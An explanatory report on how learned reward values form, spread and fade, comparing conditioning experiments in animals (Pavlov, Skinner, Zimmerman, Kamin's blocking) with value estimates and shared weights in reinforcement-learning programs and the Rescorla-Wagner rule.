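# How learned reward values change, spread and fade in brains and artificial agents

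## Reward, learned value and prediction error

Reward learning is the process by which an animal or a computer program learns to predict which situations and actions lead to good outcomes, and adjusts its behaviour to match. Psychologists began studying it in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov trained dogs to salivate at sounds that came before food, and the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner used only reward and punishment to teach cats, pigeons and other animals to open boxes and play simple games. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, grew partly out of that work. Some of its algorithms use a prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction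 errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) trace the history from the early experiments to mathematical learning rules, then to these algorithms, and then back to biology, where researchers found that the activity of certain midbrain cells was strikingly similar to the prediction error.

### Reward and value estimates

A hungry rat in a test chamber hears a click, and then a food pellet drops into a tray. The food is the reward, meaning the outcome that counts as good in itself for learning. The click means nothing to the rat at first, but after enough pairings the rat heads for the tray as soon as it hears the click. Researchers explain this by supposing that the rat's brain now holds a value estimate for the click, which is a stored prediction of how much reward will follow. If someone empties the food hopper overnight, the rat will still go to the tray at the first click next morning because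 the estimate is still there.

A program that plays noughts and crosses shows the same separation. Its designer sets the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss. Almost every position therefore brings no immediate reward, so immediate reward alone gives the program no basis for choosing an opening move. The program instead keeps a value estimate for each position, in this case the estimated chance of winning from it, and usually picks the move that leads to the highest estimate. In longer tasks, designers usually give distant rewards less weight than near ones in the value estimate.

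The parallel is useful but limited. In the program, reward is a single number that a person chose. In a rat, evolution determined what counts as reward, several brain systems contribute to it, and probably no single signal corresponds to the program's number. Anyone can print out the program's value estimates, but researchers have to infer a rat's from its behaviour or the firing of its neurons.

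Behaviour gives decent evidence that an animal has learned to predict reward. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes the standard case of a pigeon that sees a small disc light up shortly before food arrives. The pigeon starts pecking the disc, although the food comes whether it pecks or not. Such conditioned responses do not develop when experimenters scramble the timing of cue and reward, so exposure alone does not cause them. Animals also respond more when reward follows the cue sooner (very short delays aside) and more reliably, roughly as one would expect if they were predicting reward in the near future. But responses measure prediction only indirectly, because an animal can stop responding when it is full, frightened or distracted, even if its prediction has not changed.

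"Conditioned reinforcer" and "secondary reinforcer" are older laboratory terms for a once neutral cue that can strengthen behaviour because it has been paired with reward. For example, a rat can learn to press a lever that produces only a click if the click was previously paired with reward. People similarly work for money because of what it can buy.

Extinction is the procedure of presenting a cue, or allowing an action, without the reward that used to follow. Researchers also use the word for the resulting decline in responding.

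### The update rule and the learning rate

Most of the models in this field, for animals and for machines, change a value estimate with some version of one rule. Write V for the estimate, R for the reward that actually arrives, and α (alpha) for a number between 0 and 1. After each experience,

V becomes V + α(R − V).

The term in brackets is the simplest form of the prediction error, and α is the learning rate, the fraction of that error by which the estimate moves. The fuller form of the error also includes any reward that has become newly predictable. This lets a program update one estimate from another before the final reward arrives, which is called bootstrapping.

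Suppose the rat's estimate for the click is 0.5, a pellet counts as 1, and α is 0.1. If a pellet arrives, the prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A tenth of that is 0.05, so the new estimate is 0.55. If the next click also brings a pellet, the error is 0.45 and the estimate rises to 0.595. If it brings nothing, the error is 0 − 0.55 = −0.55 and the estimate drops to 0.495. The same arithmetic covers both learning and fading, and each unrewarded click lowers the estimate by the same fraction, here a tenth.

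Applying the rule repeatedly makes V a weighted average of past rewards. With α at 0.1, the latest reward has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one before that 0.081. The last seven rewards together have just over half of the weight. A higher α gives more weight to recent rewards, and at α = 1 the estimate equals the latest reward.

Alternatively, the learning rate can shrink, with 1/n used for the nth reward. The estimate is then the plain average of all rewards so far. This method is better if the odds of reward never change, because the estimate settles on the true average, but it adapts slowly if they do. After a hundred rewards, each new one shifts the estimate by only about one per cent of the error.

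A constant learning rate has the opposite fault, because the estimate keeps changing even when the reward probability stays the same. If a click brings food at random half the time, the correct estimate is 0.5. But with α fixed at 0.1, every pellet raises the estimate and every empty tray lowers it, so it fluctuates around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

Animals apparently do not have a fixed learning rate. If experimenters present a cue many times without reward before they begin pairing it with reward, the animal later learns the pairing more slowly, an effect known as latent inhibition. The animal has learned something from the unrewarded presentations, which should not happen under the rule with a constant α. The new cue's estimated value and the reward are both 0, so the error is 0 and the presentations should have no effect.

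One explanation, which *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* sets out, is that the learner keeps track of its own uncertainty as well as its estimate. For a single cue the learning rate then becomes

α = u / (u + n),

where u is the learner's uncertainty about the cue's value (a variance) and n is the noise in the reward itself. Each presentation of the cue reduces u, whether or not reward follows. If u and n both start at 1, the learning rate is 1/2 on the first presentation, 1/3 on the second and 1/4 on the third. By the time the pairings begin, the animal is fairly confident that the cue predicts nothing, and it takes more evidence to shift it. The same formula accounts for a second finding, that animals usually learn more slowly about cues that only sometimes bring reward, since unreliable reward means a larger n. It is an account of why the learning rate falls and not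 a direct measurement of anyone's uncertainty, but it does show that two learners with identical value estimates can respond quite differently to the same new reward.

### One entry per situation, or shared weights

The simplest way for a program to store value estimates is a table with one entry per situation. Each update changes only one entry. This works for noughts and crosses but not for backgammon, which has around 10^20 positions. A program could visit only a tiny fraction of them, and the table would hold no useful estimates for the rest.

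The alternative is to compute the estimate from features that many situations share, using adjustable numbers called weights. For example, suppose a program describes positions by three features: holding the centre, holding a corner, and having two in a row. Each feature has a weight that starts at 0, and the value estimate for a position is the sum of the weights for the features present. Position A has the centre and two in a row, while position B has the centre and a corner.

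The program reaches A and then wins. The error is 1, and with α at 0.1 the program adds 0.1 to each of the two weights involved. The estimate for A is now 0.2. The estimate for B has also risen, from 0 to 0.1, because B shares the centre weight, even though the program has never reached B. Next the program reaches B and loses. The error is 0 − 0.1, so the program subtracts 0.01 from both the centre weight and the corner weight. The estimate for B falls to 0.08. The estimate for A also falls, from 0.2 to 0.19, even though the program has not returned to A.

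| After | Table: A | Table: B | Shared weights: A | Shared weights: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then a win | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B, then a loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

A value network is a neural network that does this on a large scale. It outputs value estimates, may have millions of weights, and learns its own features during training instead of taking them from a designer. When an update for one input changes the outputs for other inputs, researchers call the effect interference. Interference is often desirable, since a program can make a sensible guess about a new position only because earlier updates for similar positions have already changed its estimate. But a network normally has far fewer weights than there are situations, so no setting of the weights gets every estimate right, and correcting one estimate can make others less accurate.

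### Why dopamine neurons come into it

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence other neurons. The dopamine neurons relevant here sit in two neighbouring clusters in the midbrain, the substantia nigra pars compacta and the ventral tegmental area. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes their strong projections to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that plays a large part in learning from reward. Their firing resembles R − V. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals*, 75 to 80 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons fire a short burst, within a tenth of a second, when food or drink arrives unpredicted. They do not respond to a fully predicted reward. When a reward is worse than predicted, their firing falls below its usual three to five impulses a second. Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine reward prediction error coding*, reports signals of this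 kind in most midbrain dopamine neurons of humans, monkeys and rodents. On the standard account, which *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* restates, these changes in firing act as a teaching signal that updates stored value.

If dopamine firing encodes R − V, and V is a weighted average of past rewards, then firing at the moment of reward should also depend on earlier rewards, with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step back. Bayer and Glimcher found this pattern in their recordings in 2005, according to *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*. Ten years later, Eshel and colleagues showed that predicted reward is subtracted from the dopamine response, as in R − V, and that models in which it divides the response fit worse. Stimulating dopamine neurons during extinction can also offset the decline in responding, so the signal seems to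 drive learning as well as accompany it.

Researchers dispute how far the match extends. Dudhabhate and Costa call the hypothesis one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience but acknowledge some controversy. One reason is that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, where no reward was at stake, as Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) report in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*. The match is looser still for how learned values are stored. Modellers often treat the connections from cortex to striatum as the brain's version of adjustable weights, which is a fair analogy but not a literal description. In the simple rule, an active input and a prediction error are enough to change a weight, whereas changing those connections also requires the receiving neuron in the striatum to be active.

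### Three questions

A value estimate can change even when the reward has not. Researchers use "drift" for almost any change in an estimate over time, so the term covers several causes. The estimate for the half-rewarded click drifts because of noise, while the estimate for position A drifted because of an update made for position B. An estimate might also fade through disuse, or change because it was learned from another estimate that has changed. These causes call for different remedies, if any, so researchers have to identify the cause in each case.

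Changing one value estimate can change others. In machines, the clearest mechanism is shared weights, because an engineer can trace the change from weight to weight. In animals, the possible mechanisms are harder to separate. Two cues may have features in common, they may have appeared together and so shared a single prediction error, or one may have acquired its value from the other. It also matters in practice whether the change spreads to the situations where it helps.

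A learned response can fade because the value behind it has been erased, suppressed or forgotten. Erasure means that unrewarded experience has overwritten the old value. Suppression means that the old value survives but later learning holds the response down. Forgetting means that the value has decayed with time or disuse, even without unrewarded trials. For the program with a table, extinction can only be erasure, because the table holds one number per situation and each update replaces it. An entry that has risen to 0.9 and returned to 0 is identical to one that never changed. A brain may store more than one number per cue. An experimenter who sees only that the rat no longer goes to the tray cannot tell which of the three has happened, and has to test whether the response comes back without any new pairing of click and food, and how quickly the rat relearns when the food returns.

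## How neutral cues become rewarding and then fade, 1927 to 1962

Pavlov measured how a learned response fades as well as how it forms. In work published in English in 1927, he took dogs that already salivated at a cue, such as a metronome, and repeated the cue without food until they stopped salivating, a process called extinction. In one experiment, extinction took longer when the gaps between presentations were longer: 15 minutes with 2-minute gaps, 20 minutes with 4-minute gaps, 54 minutes with 8-minute gaps, and more than two hours with 16-minute gaps.

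The times differ widely, but in each case the dog needed between five and about eight unrewarded presentations. If the learned value had decayed with time, the gap between presentations would have made little difference to how long it lasted. The result fits the update rule better, because under that rule waiting does not change the estimate. It does not show whether the old learning was gone. Pavlov thought a separate process of inhibition suppressed the response. Skinner saw no need for such a process, although he too found that some responding came back after a rest, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery.

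Skinner gave hungry rats a lever that ran a food dispenser, which clicked and dropped a pellet at each press. Four rats each earned about 100 pellets, and the next day he disconnected the dispenser. The rats pressed rapidly at first, then in bursts with longer and longer pauses, and made about 75 to 100 presses in the hour. But disconnecting the dispenser had removed the click as well as the food, so the experiment could not show whether the click itself had become rewarding.

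### A click that works as a reward

Early experiments had already hinted that a cue could have some of the same effects as food. Pavlov showed a dog a black square for 10 seconds and, 15 seconds later, started a metronome that the dog had learned to connect with food, but gave it no food. After ten such presentations, the dog salivated slightly at the square. *Principles of Psychology*, a textbook from about 1950, describes two further experiments from 1929. In one, chicks that were used to eating rice ran faster down a runway towards rice behind glass, though only in the first trials. In the other, rats learned a maze with fourteen choice points that led only to a white compartment they had previously passthrough on their way to food.

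Skinner's 1938 experiment is the standard demonstration that a neutral cue can become rewarding. He paired the click of a food dispenser with food sixty times for four rats, until they went to the tray as soon as they heard it. He then connected the lever to the empty dispenser for the first time, so that a press produced only the click. The rats had never received food for pressing the lever.

All four rats pressed, about as many times as rats usually do in extinction after a similar number of food rewards, but they never reached the high early rate of those rats. Skinner described the records as flattened extinction curves. The click was probably losing its power while it was training the rats to press, because every click in the test came without food.

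In the same year, Bugelski trained rats to press a lever that produced a click and food. He then stopped the food for all of them but kept the click for some. Pressing declined more slowly in the rats that still heard the click. A related effect appears when an experimenter waits until a rat has almost stopped pressing and then reconnects the empty food dispenser. The rat responds with a new burst of presses.

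### Three tests and what each confounds

Bugelski's method became the first of three standard tests for a conditioned reinforcer, but it has a serious weakness. During training, a rat presses, hears a click and finds food. Extinction with the click removes only the food, while extinction without it removes both and so resembles training less. The rat may therefore press for longer with the click even if the click is not rewarding, because the similarity to training makes it harder to notice that the food has stopped.

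In Skinner's method, the animal learns a new response for the cue alone. This avoids that objection because the rat has no earlier lever training for the test to resemble. But a rat may press for any novel noise, or a familiar cue may make it more active in general, so the experimenter needs to compare the cue with one that has never been paired with food. Skinner also noticed that dispenser training increased pressing in perhaps most of his rats, even while the lever was disconnected from the dispenser. He suspected that the lever's own small noises were enough like the dispenser's to send the rat to the tray. If so, the number of presses overstates what the click itself adds.

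The response also has to be new. *Function matters*, a review of clicker training (in which trainers use a click to tell an animal it has done the right thing), found only one study that had tested whether a clicker could train a new behaviour. The animals in that study had already learned to press a lever, and the "new" behaviour, pressing a flap, took the same movement. The review therefore questions whether anyone has shown the clicker to be a conditioned reinforcer in animal training, although trainers routinely describe it as one.

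The third test is a chained schedule. Suppose a pigeon pecks a white disc until it turns green, then pecks the green disc until food arrives. If the pigeon pecks white faster than it would without the colour change, the green light may be rewarding the earlier pecks. Because food still arrives at the end, the green light does not lose its power during the test, but the delayed food may itself maintain pecking at the white disc. The green light also signals what to do next. The textbook treats the roles of reward and signal as hard to separate. It cites a 1950 experiment in which Dinsmoor presented rats with a food-related cue during extinction, either before each press, as a signal, or after it, as a consequence. The two groups pressed equally often, and swapping their procedures made no difference.

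None of the three tests shows what the animal is working for. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, points out that a rat pressing for a cue may want the cue as an end in itself, or only as a means because it expects food to follow. Nobody could tell these apart from press counts alone, and experimenters later tried to do so by making the food unattractive.

### Pairings that make the effect last

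Psychologists wanted to use such cues to explain long sequences of behaviour, but a cue that lost its power within an hour or so could hardly do that. In the late 1950s D. W. Zimmerman found a way to make the effect last. He trained thirsty rats to respond to a buzzer for water, and gradually reduced the water until it followed only one buzzer in ten. Then he stopped the water altogether and introduced a lever that sounded the buzzer only for the first press after a set interval. The rats pressed the lever often and kept pressing it.

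Zimmerman had made two things intermittent, and they probably helped in different ways. The first was the water. If water follows one buzzer in ten at random, ten buzzers in a row will bring no water about 35 per cent of the time, and twenty in a row about 12 per cent of the time. A rat trained this way has little reason to conclude from several buzzers without water that the water has stopped. For a rat that got water after every buzzer, the first buzzer without water is unlike anything in training.

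The second was the buzzer. Suppose a rat presses ten times a minute for an hour. If every press sounds the buzzer, the rat hears it 600 times without getting water. If the buzzer can sound only once a minute, the rat hears it about 60 times for the same number of presses. Each buzzer without water may make the sound a little less rewarding, but the rat now presses about ten times per buzzer instead of once.

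The simple update rule accounts for the second effect but not the first. If water counts as 1, the estimate rises to about 1 when water follows every buzzer and to about 0.1 when it follows one in ten. During extinction both estimates shrink by the same fraction at each step, so the buzzer that always brought water should stay ten times as valuable. A learning rate that falls when reward is unreliable would slow the decline of the lower estimate, but that estimate would still start at a tenth of the other. The size of a value estimate and how long it lasts are therefore different things, and a rat's persistence is a poor guide to how much reward it expects.

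It is also uncertain how much of the lasting effect came from the buzzer. In a version that Zimmerman published in 1959, a press sounded the buzzer and gave the rat access to a runway. Wike and Platt used that method in *Reinforcement schedules and bar pressing*, comparing food or drink on every training trial with reward on only some trials, a buzzer on every occasion with a buzzer on some, and buzzer plus runway with runway alone. None of these changes made a significant difference. Access to a runway may well be rewarding in itself, and on these results it could account for much of the pressing, although a null result does not prove that the buzzer did nothing.

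### How often reward comes with the cue

Other experimenters studied what makes a cue rewarding. Bersh gave groups of rats between 0 and 120 pairings of a light with a food pellet, then let them press a lever for the light alone. More pairings made the light more effective, up to a ceiling. In another experiment he turned the light on between 0 and 10 seconds before the pellet, and about one second worked best. The first experiment used rats that had already learned to press the lever and then stopped, so the light was reviving an old response. Its results are therefore better evidence of how the number of pairings changes a light's effect than of how well a light can train a new response.

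A neutral cue does not become rewarding just by appearing together with food. Schoenfeld, Antonitis and Bersh turned on a light for one second while rats were already eating a pellet, a hundred times for each rat. When the rats could later press a lever to turn on the light, the light had no effect on their pressing. During training, the light had come on only after the rat had the food in its mouth, so it could not predict the food.

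Notterman showed in 1950 that a cue's reward value depends on more than the number of times it is paired with food. He gave every rat fifty runs down a lit runway to food, interspersed with 0, 10, 25, 50 or 100 runs in the dark without food, depending on the group. He then ran all the rats in the dark without food for 94 trials, which slowed them down, and brought back the light at the end of the run. The light sped up the rats more if they had had more dark runs in training, because they had learned a sharper contrast between light and dark.

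The American psychologists Kelleher and Gollub (1962) brought this scattered work together in *A Review of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement*. They examined chains of cues and responses, and asked when the cues in a chained schedule become conditioned reinforcers. Psychologists associate their review with the rule that a cue's power depends on how often reward arrives in its presence. For example, one light might stay on for one minute and another for three, each bringing one food pellet. Food is equally certain with both, and a rat may have had equal numbers of pairings, but food is three times as frequent during the first light, so under this rule the first light is the stronger reinforcer.

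This rule fits with value estimates, since an animal that predicts reward in the near future should prefer the shorter light. Two of the older results show its limits. Notterman's lit runs all ended in food for every group of rats, so the frequency of food in the light cannot explain why the groups differed. The explanation also has to include what happened in the dark. Zimmerman's buzzer rarely brought water in the last stage of training, yet the rats pressed for it persistently. The rule may be a good guide to how attractive a cue is while reward continues, but a worse guide to how long the attraction lasts afterwards.

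### Strengthening or signposting

Kelleher and Gollub still wrote about cues that reinforce, but by the 1990s the idea was in some doubt. In *Conditioned reinforcement*, Williams (1994) noted that learning textbooks had given it less attention over the previous decade, partly because major theorists had criticised it and partly because it was no longer clear what it explained.

Because a chain ends in food, it is hard to tell whether the cues or the food keep the animal responding. The observing procedure, which L. B. Wyckoff introduced in 1952, avoids this problem by using two separate responses. Pecks on one key occasionally produce food during some periods and never do during others, but nothing on the key shows the pigeon which kind of period it is. A peck on a second key briefly turns on a colour that does show this. The second key never delivers food, so if the pigeon keeps pecking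 it, the colours are the obvious reason.

Shahan and his colleagues used this procedure to ask whether colours strengthen pecking as food does. They measured resistance to change. Suppose a pigeon pecks one key 60 times a minute and another 30 times a minute. If feeding it before the session reduces the rates to 30 and 15, both have fallen by half, so pecking is equally resistant on the two keys. Many experiments had found that more frequent food makes behaviour more resistant, and according to one influential theory, resistance is the proper measure of how strong a response is.

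*The Resistance to Change of Observing* (Shahan, Magee and Dobberstein, 2003) compared a part of the session in which food was frequent with a part in which it was rarer. Pigeons pecked for the colours faster in the richer part, and those pecks held up better when the experimenters fed the birds beforehand or gave them free food during breaks. This agrees with the rule from 1962, but the food rather than the colours could have caused it. Two years later, *Rate of Conditioned Reinforcement Affects Observing Rate But Not Resistance to Change* (Shahan and Podlesnik) varied how often the colours themselves appeared. More frequent colours raised the rate of pecking but did not make it more resistant to disruption.

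If colours worked just as food does, they should have raised both. However, in *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate* (2006), Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez found that the frequency of food-related colours affected choice even when the frequency of food did not change, as one would expect if the colours were rewards in their own right. In *Resistance to change and frequency of response-dependent stimuli uncorrelated with reinforcement* (2009), Podlesnik, Ward and colleagues let responses produce stimuli that had no connection with food. The same animals received these stimuli at a high rate in one part of the session and a low rate in another, and their responding was more resistant to change in the low-rate part. Food normally has the opposite effect. But these stimuli predicted nothing, so the result is better evidence about the effects of a simple stimulus change than about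 conditioned reinforcers.

Shahan (2010), in *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, suggested that such cues may act as signposts. The pigeon would peck for the colour because it shows the way to food, much as a driver might take a detour to read a road sign without enjoying the sign itself. More frequent cues could then increase the rate of pecking without making it more resistant to disruption, which would explain why rate and resistance did not always change together. Shahan also took seriously the possibility that food itself guides behaviour in this way rather than strengthening it. If so, the difference between real and conditioned reinforcers is much smaller, though not in the way the early experimenters had in mind.

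Bell and McDevitt (2014), in *Conditioned Reinforcement*, describe three related alternatives that all treat the cue as information about how far away reward is. The cue may mark the response, helping the animal connect it with later food. It may bridge the delay between the response and the food, or it may help the animal time the food's arrival. As evidence against such accounts, they cite experiments by Williams and Dunn in which conditioned reinforcers could replace food while animals learned to tell stimuli apart.

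How far to accept Shahan's argument depends largely on whether resistance to change measures strength. A critic can accept all his results and reply that response rate and choice are equally good measures, and that the colours behaved like rewards on both. The signpost account fits the older findings well, including the useless light during eating and the extra power of a light that contrasted with darkness. But a stored value estimate also depends on what a cue predicts, so those findings are consistent with learned value. They count against the simpler idea that a cue becomes rewarding just by appearing with food.

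### Tokens and money

A token is a conditioned reinforcer that an animal can hold, save and spend. In 1936 Wolfe trained chimpanzees to put poker chips and brass slugs into a vending machine to get grapes, one for each token. They quickly learned to work a lever that delivered only tokens. When a blue disc bought two grapes, a white disc one and a brass disc nothing, they preferred blue to white and white to brass. They kept working when they had to wait before spending, and would save twenty or thirty discs. However, they placed somewhat more value on discs they could spend at once. In 1937 Cowles confirmed many of these results and found that chimpanzees could learn to tell colours, patterns and sizes apart when their only immediate reward was tokens, which they carried to another room and exchanged for raisins.

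These effects lasted longer than any in Skinner's click experiment, probably mainly because the chimpanzees kept exchanging discs for grapes at the vending machine, and each exchange paired the two again. They mostly left brass discs alone, which could not be exchanged for anything, and probably chose one occasionally because it resembled the discs that worked. The token results therefore do not show that learned value can last indefinitely without reward.

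The chimpanzees also seem to have known what each token was for. Wolfe used black discs for food and yellow ones for water, and the animals chose black when hungry and yellow when thirsty. One chimpanzee had learned to use light-blue discs to return to its living quarters or to play with the experimenter. It twice used them in what looked like an attempt to escape the test, once when a white rat appeared in the room and once when a photographer arrived. These choices are easier to explain if a token is a way to get a particular outcome than if it carries a fixed amount of value.

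Money keeps its power for a similar reason. People keep accepting coins because shops keep taking them, so each purchase renews the connection. But people can respond differently from Skinner's rats when the exchange stops. If a government announces that a banknote will be worthless from tomorrow, most people will refuse it tomorrow without first trying to spend one, because they know it has lost its value. The rats had to hear the click without food before it lost its value to them.

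Many psychologists have nevertheless given money a special status, arguing that a cue paired with many different rewards becomes a "generalized" reinforcer, which works whatever the person currently needs. *Principles of Psychology* goes further and calls all conditioned reinforcement "purely general". In its example, a cue that thirsty rats have learned to connect with water can later train them to pull a chain when they are hungry but not thirsty. The book cites Estes's 1949 experiments for the claim that a cue can still reinforce after such a change of need.

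That is weak support for generalized reinforcers, since a cue paired only with water cannot show what pairing with many rewards adds. The book relies on everyday examples for money, praise and social approval, and it qualifies some of them. A mother may seem to keep her influence over her grown children long after she has stopped feeding them, but she often still gives them dinner when they meet, and while they are apart there are no unrewarded meetings to weaken her influence. A proper test would pair a cue with a single reward for one group of animals and with several rewards for another, keeping the number of pairings equal, and then compare how hard each group works for the cue under a new need and how soon it stops. Without such a comparison, it may be possible to explain the broad appeal of money without a special kind of reinforcer, because at almost any moment a person wants something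 that money can buy.

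## Cues that share one prediction error, from 1968

Early experimenters usually gave a rat one cue and measured its value. But a pellet that follows a click also follows the light of a lamp, the hum of a fan and whatever the rat has just done, and any of these could gain value from the pellet. How a learner divides credit among them became a central problem in the late 1960s, although Thorndike had come across a version of it in 1933.

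### The spread of effect

Thorndike gave people a long list of words and asked them to answer each with a number from 1 to 10. He said "right" after a few arbitrarily chosen answers and "wrong" after the others. When he went through the list again, people tended to repeat the numbers he had called right. They also repeated some of the wrong numbers, more often when the word was close in the list to one whose answer he had called right. Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, reports that Thorndike considered this "spread of effect" the most significant finding of his career.

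The psychologist Leo Postman describes two explanations that Thorndike considered. A reward might sometimes strengthen a neighbouring answer instead of the rewarded one, or it might strengthen several answers at once. Either process would be mechanical, since nobody has a good reason to repeat a wrong answer because the next one was right.

Critics found less mechanical explanations. Jenkins and Sheffield noticed that people repeated the neighbouring errors only when they also repeated the rewarded number. People tend to guess numbers in habitual sequences, so someone who says 7 again may also repeat the number they usually say next. Zirkle changed the order of the words between readings and found that the effect stayed with the position in the list, not with the word. Wallach and Henle told people they were in a test of extra-sensory perception, in which a right answer might not be right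 next time. These people did not repeat even the rewarded answers more often than other answers.

The spread to earlier answers was also questionable, because Thorndike gave his rewards fairly close together and an answer that came before one reward often came soon after another. According to Hearst, psychologists now accept that the effect spreads to answers after a reward but not to those before it, and they usually attribute it to people confusing nearby positions in the list. The 1933 result is therefore weak evidence that reward itself spreads from one response to another. Better evidence came much later, from monkeys with brain damage.

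### Kamin's blocking experiment

In the 1960s the usual view was that a neutral cue comes to affect behavior if it appears together with something important, such as food or shock. Leon Kamin of McMaster University tested what happens when two cues appear together and the animal already knows about one of them. He reported the main results in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967) and published them more fully in 1968.

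Hungry rats first learned to press a bar for food at a steady rate. Kamin then turned on a noise, a light or both for three minutes and gave the rats a half-second shock at the end. As a rat learns that a cue predicts shock, it stops pressing while the cue is on. Kamin measured this with a suppression ratio, the number of presses during the cue divided by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the cue has no effect, and 0 means the rat stops pressing completely. Kamin tested all the groups below with the light alone.

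| Training, with a shock on every trial | Suppression ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| 8 trials of light and noise together | 0.05 |
| 16 trials of noise, then 8 of light and noise | 0.45 |
| 8 trials of light and noise, then 16 of noise | 0.25 |
| 24 trials of noise | 0.44 |

The rats in the top two rows had the same eight pairings of light and shock. The light almost stopped the rats that had no earlier training, but it hardly affected those that had already been trained with the noise, whose ratio was about the same as that of rats that had never seen the light before. Kamin called this blocking, and he found it again when he trained the light first and then added the noise. In the rats trained with the noise first, eight pairings produced no measurable learning about the light in this test, so pairing alone is not enough to produce learning.

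The rats in the third row had the same trials as those in the second but in a different order, and they did learn about the light. They showed less fear of it than the rats in the top row, which Kamin attributed to the four days between their last trial with the light and the test. If he was right, the difference was due to drift over time, which the simple update rule does not include.

Kamin first thought that rats busy with the noise did not notice the light. He rejected this idea after looking at 153 rats on the first trial that combined the light with the noise. Their median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 before the shock arrived, so they had noticed that something was different. He then proposed that an animal learns only when the outcome surprises it. The noise already predicted the shock, so the rat had nothing to learn about the light.

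When Kamin added the light and raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps at the same time, the rats learned about the light, with a ratio of 0.14. A strong shock throughout gave 0.36, not significantly different from the ordinary block, so the change in the shock mattered more than its strength. In Kamin's *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, rats that had only 4 trials with the noise beforehand showed a partial block, with a ratio of 0.26. Increasing the trials with both cues from 8 to 24 did not overcome the full block.

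A more sensitive test showed that the block was not quite total. Kamin gave some blocked rats four more trials in which the light alone came before the shock, and they learned faster than rats that were new to the light (average ratios of 0.28 and 0.38). But rats that had seen the light with the noise on only one trial did just as well as those that had seen it on eight. The rats had therefore learned a little about the light on the first trial and apparently nothing on the next seven. Kamin proposed that the new light made the rats slightly less sure that the shock would come, so the shock slightly surprised them on that first trial.

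These experiments all used shock, so the values are predictions of harm, not reward. Kamin mentions that his colleague H. M. Jenkins got very similar results with pigeons working for food.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea of surprise into an equation. In a slightly simplified form, each cue that is present changes by

change in V = α(λ − ΣV).

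Here λ (lambda) is the value that the outcome can support, for example 1 for a pellet and 0 for no pellet. ΣV is the sum of the value estimates of all the cues present. The value estimates of absent cues do not change.

For a single cue, this is the update rule from the start of the report. With several cues, the learner adds up their values and changes the value of every cue present by the same error, as the noughts-and-crosses program did with its features. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* derives the rule as gradient descent on the squared prediction error, which moves the values in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Engineers train neural networks on the same principle, so an update also spreads through a network's weights.

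Under the rule, the chamber can be a cue, just as a light or noise can. Free food between clicks can therefore give value to the chamber and leave less for the click to gain.

### How fast a single cue fades and wanders

A cue that appears alone and unrewarded keeps a fraction 1 − α of its value at each presentation, regardless of the time between presentations. At α = 0.1, its value after n presentations is 0.9ⁿ times the original, so it halves after about 6.6 presentations. At α = 0.01, halving takes about 69 presentations.

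A low learning rate therefore makes a value last. It also makes it steadier when reward is random. If a reward of size 1 arrives with probability p, the variance of the estimate settles at

α × p(1 − p) / (2 − α).

With p at 0.5, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.11 for α = 0.1 and about 0.035 for α = 0.01.

| Learning rate α | Unrewarded presentations until the value halves | Standard deviation with reward half the time |
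|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.035 |

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes a learned value last about ten times as long, but reduces the estimate's random fluctuations only to about a third of their size. It also makes the learner ten times slower to adjust to a real change. A small real change is hard to tell from random fluctuation by looking at the estimate alone. At α = 0.1, an estimate of 0.4 for a cue that is rewarded half the time is less than one standard deviation from the correct value of 0.5.

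### What a second cue changes

A second cue can speed up the fading of a cue's learned value, stop it, or cause it even though every reward still arrives. The table shows how the value of a cue X changes at α = 0.1. X starts at 1, except in the blocking row, where it is the newly added cue and starts at 0.

| What happens on each trial | Start | After 1 trial | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
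| Blocking: X joins a cue worth 1, reward of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overexpectation: X joins a cue worth 1, reward of 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Extinction of X alone | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Extinction of X with another cue worth 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| X unrewarded beside a cue worth −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In blocking, the old cue already predicts a reward of 1, and the reward is 1. The error is therefore 0, so the new cue's value stays at 0 no matter how many trials follow.

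In overexpectation, two cues have each separately come to predict a reward of 1. When they appear together, the prediction is 2, but only one reward arrives. The error is 1 − 2 = −1, so each cue's value falls by 0.1. The values keep falling over repeated trials until they add up to 1, with each at 0.5, even though neither cue has ever appeared without a reward.

When two such cues appear together without reward, the first error is −2 instead of −1. Each cue loses a fifth of its value on every trial instead of a tenth, so its value halves in about 3.1 trials rather than 6.6.

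A cue with a negative value is called an inhibitor. A cue usually becomes an inhibitor by signalling that an otherwise predicted reward will not come. When a cue with a value of 1 appears together with an inhibitor with a value of −1, their values add up to a prediction of 0. If no reward arrives, the error is 0, so the first cue keeps its full value through any number of unrewarded trials, an effect called protection from extinction.

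The rule corrects only the sum of the cues' values. If two cues always appear together and a reward of 1 follows, values of 1 and 0 are as stable as 0.5 and 0.5, and which pair is learned depends on the animal's history. The value learned for a cue can therefore stay wrong as long as that cue never appears alone.

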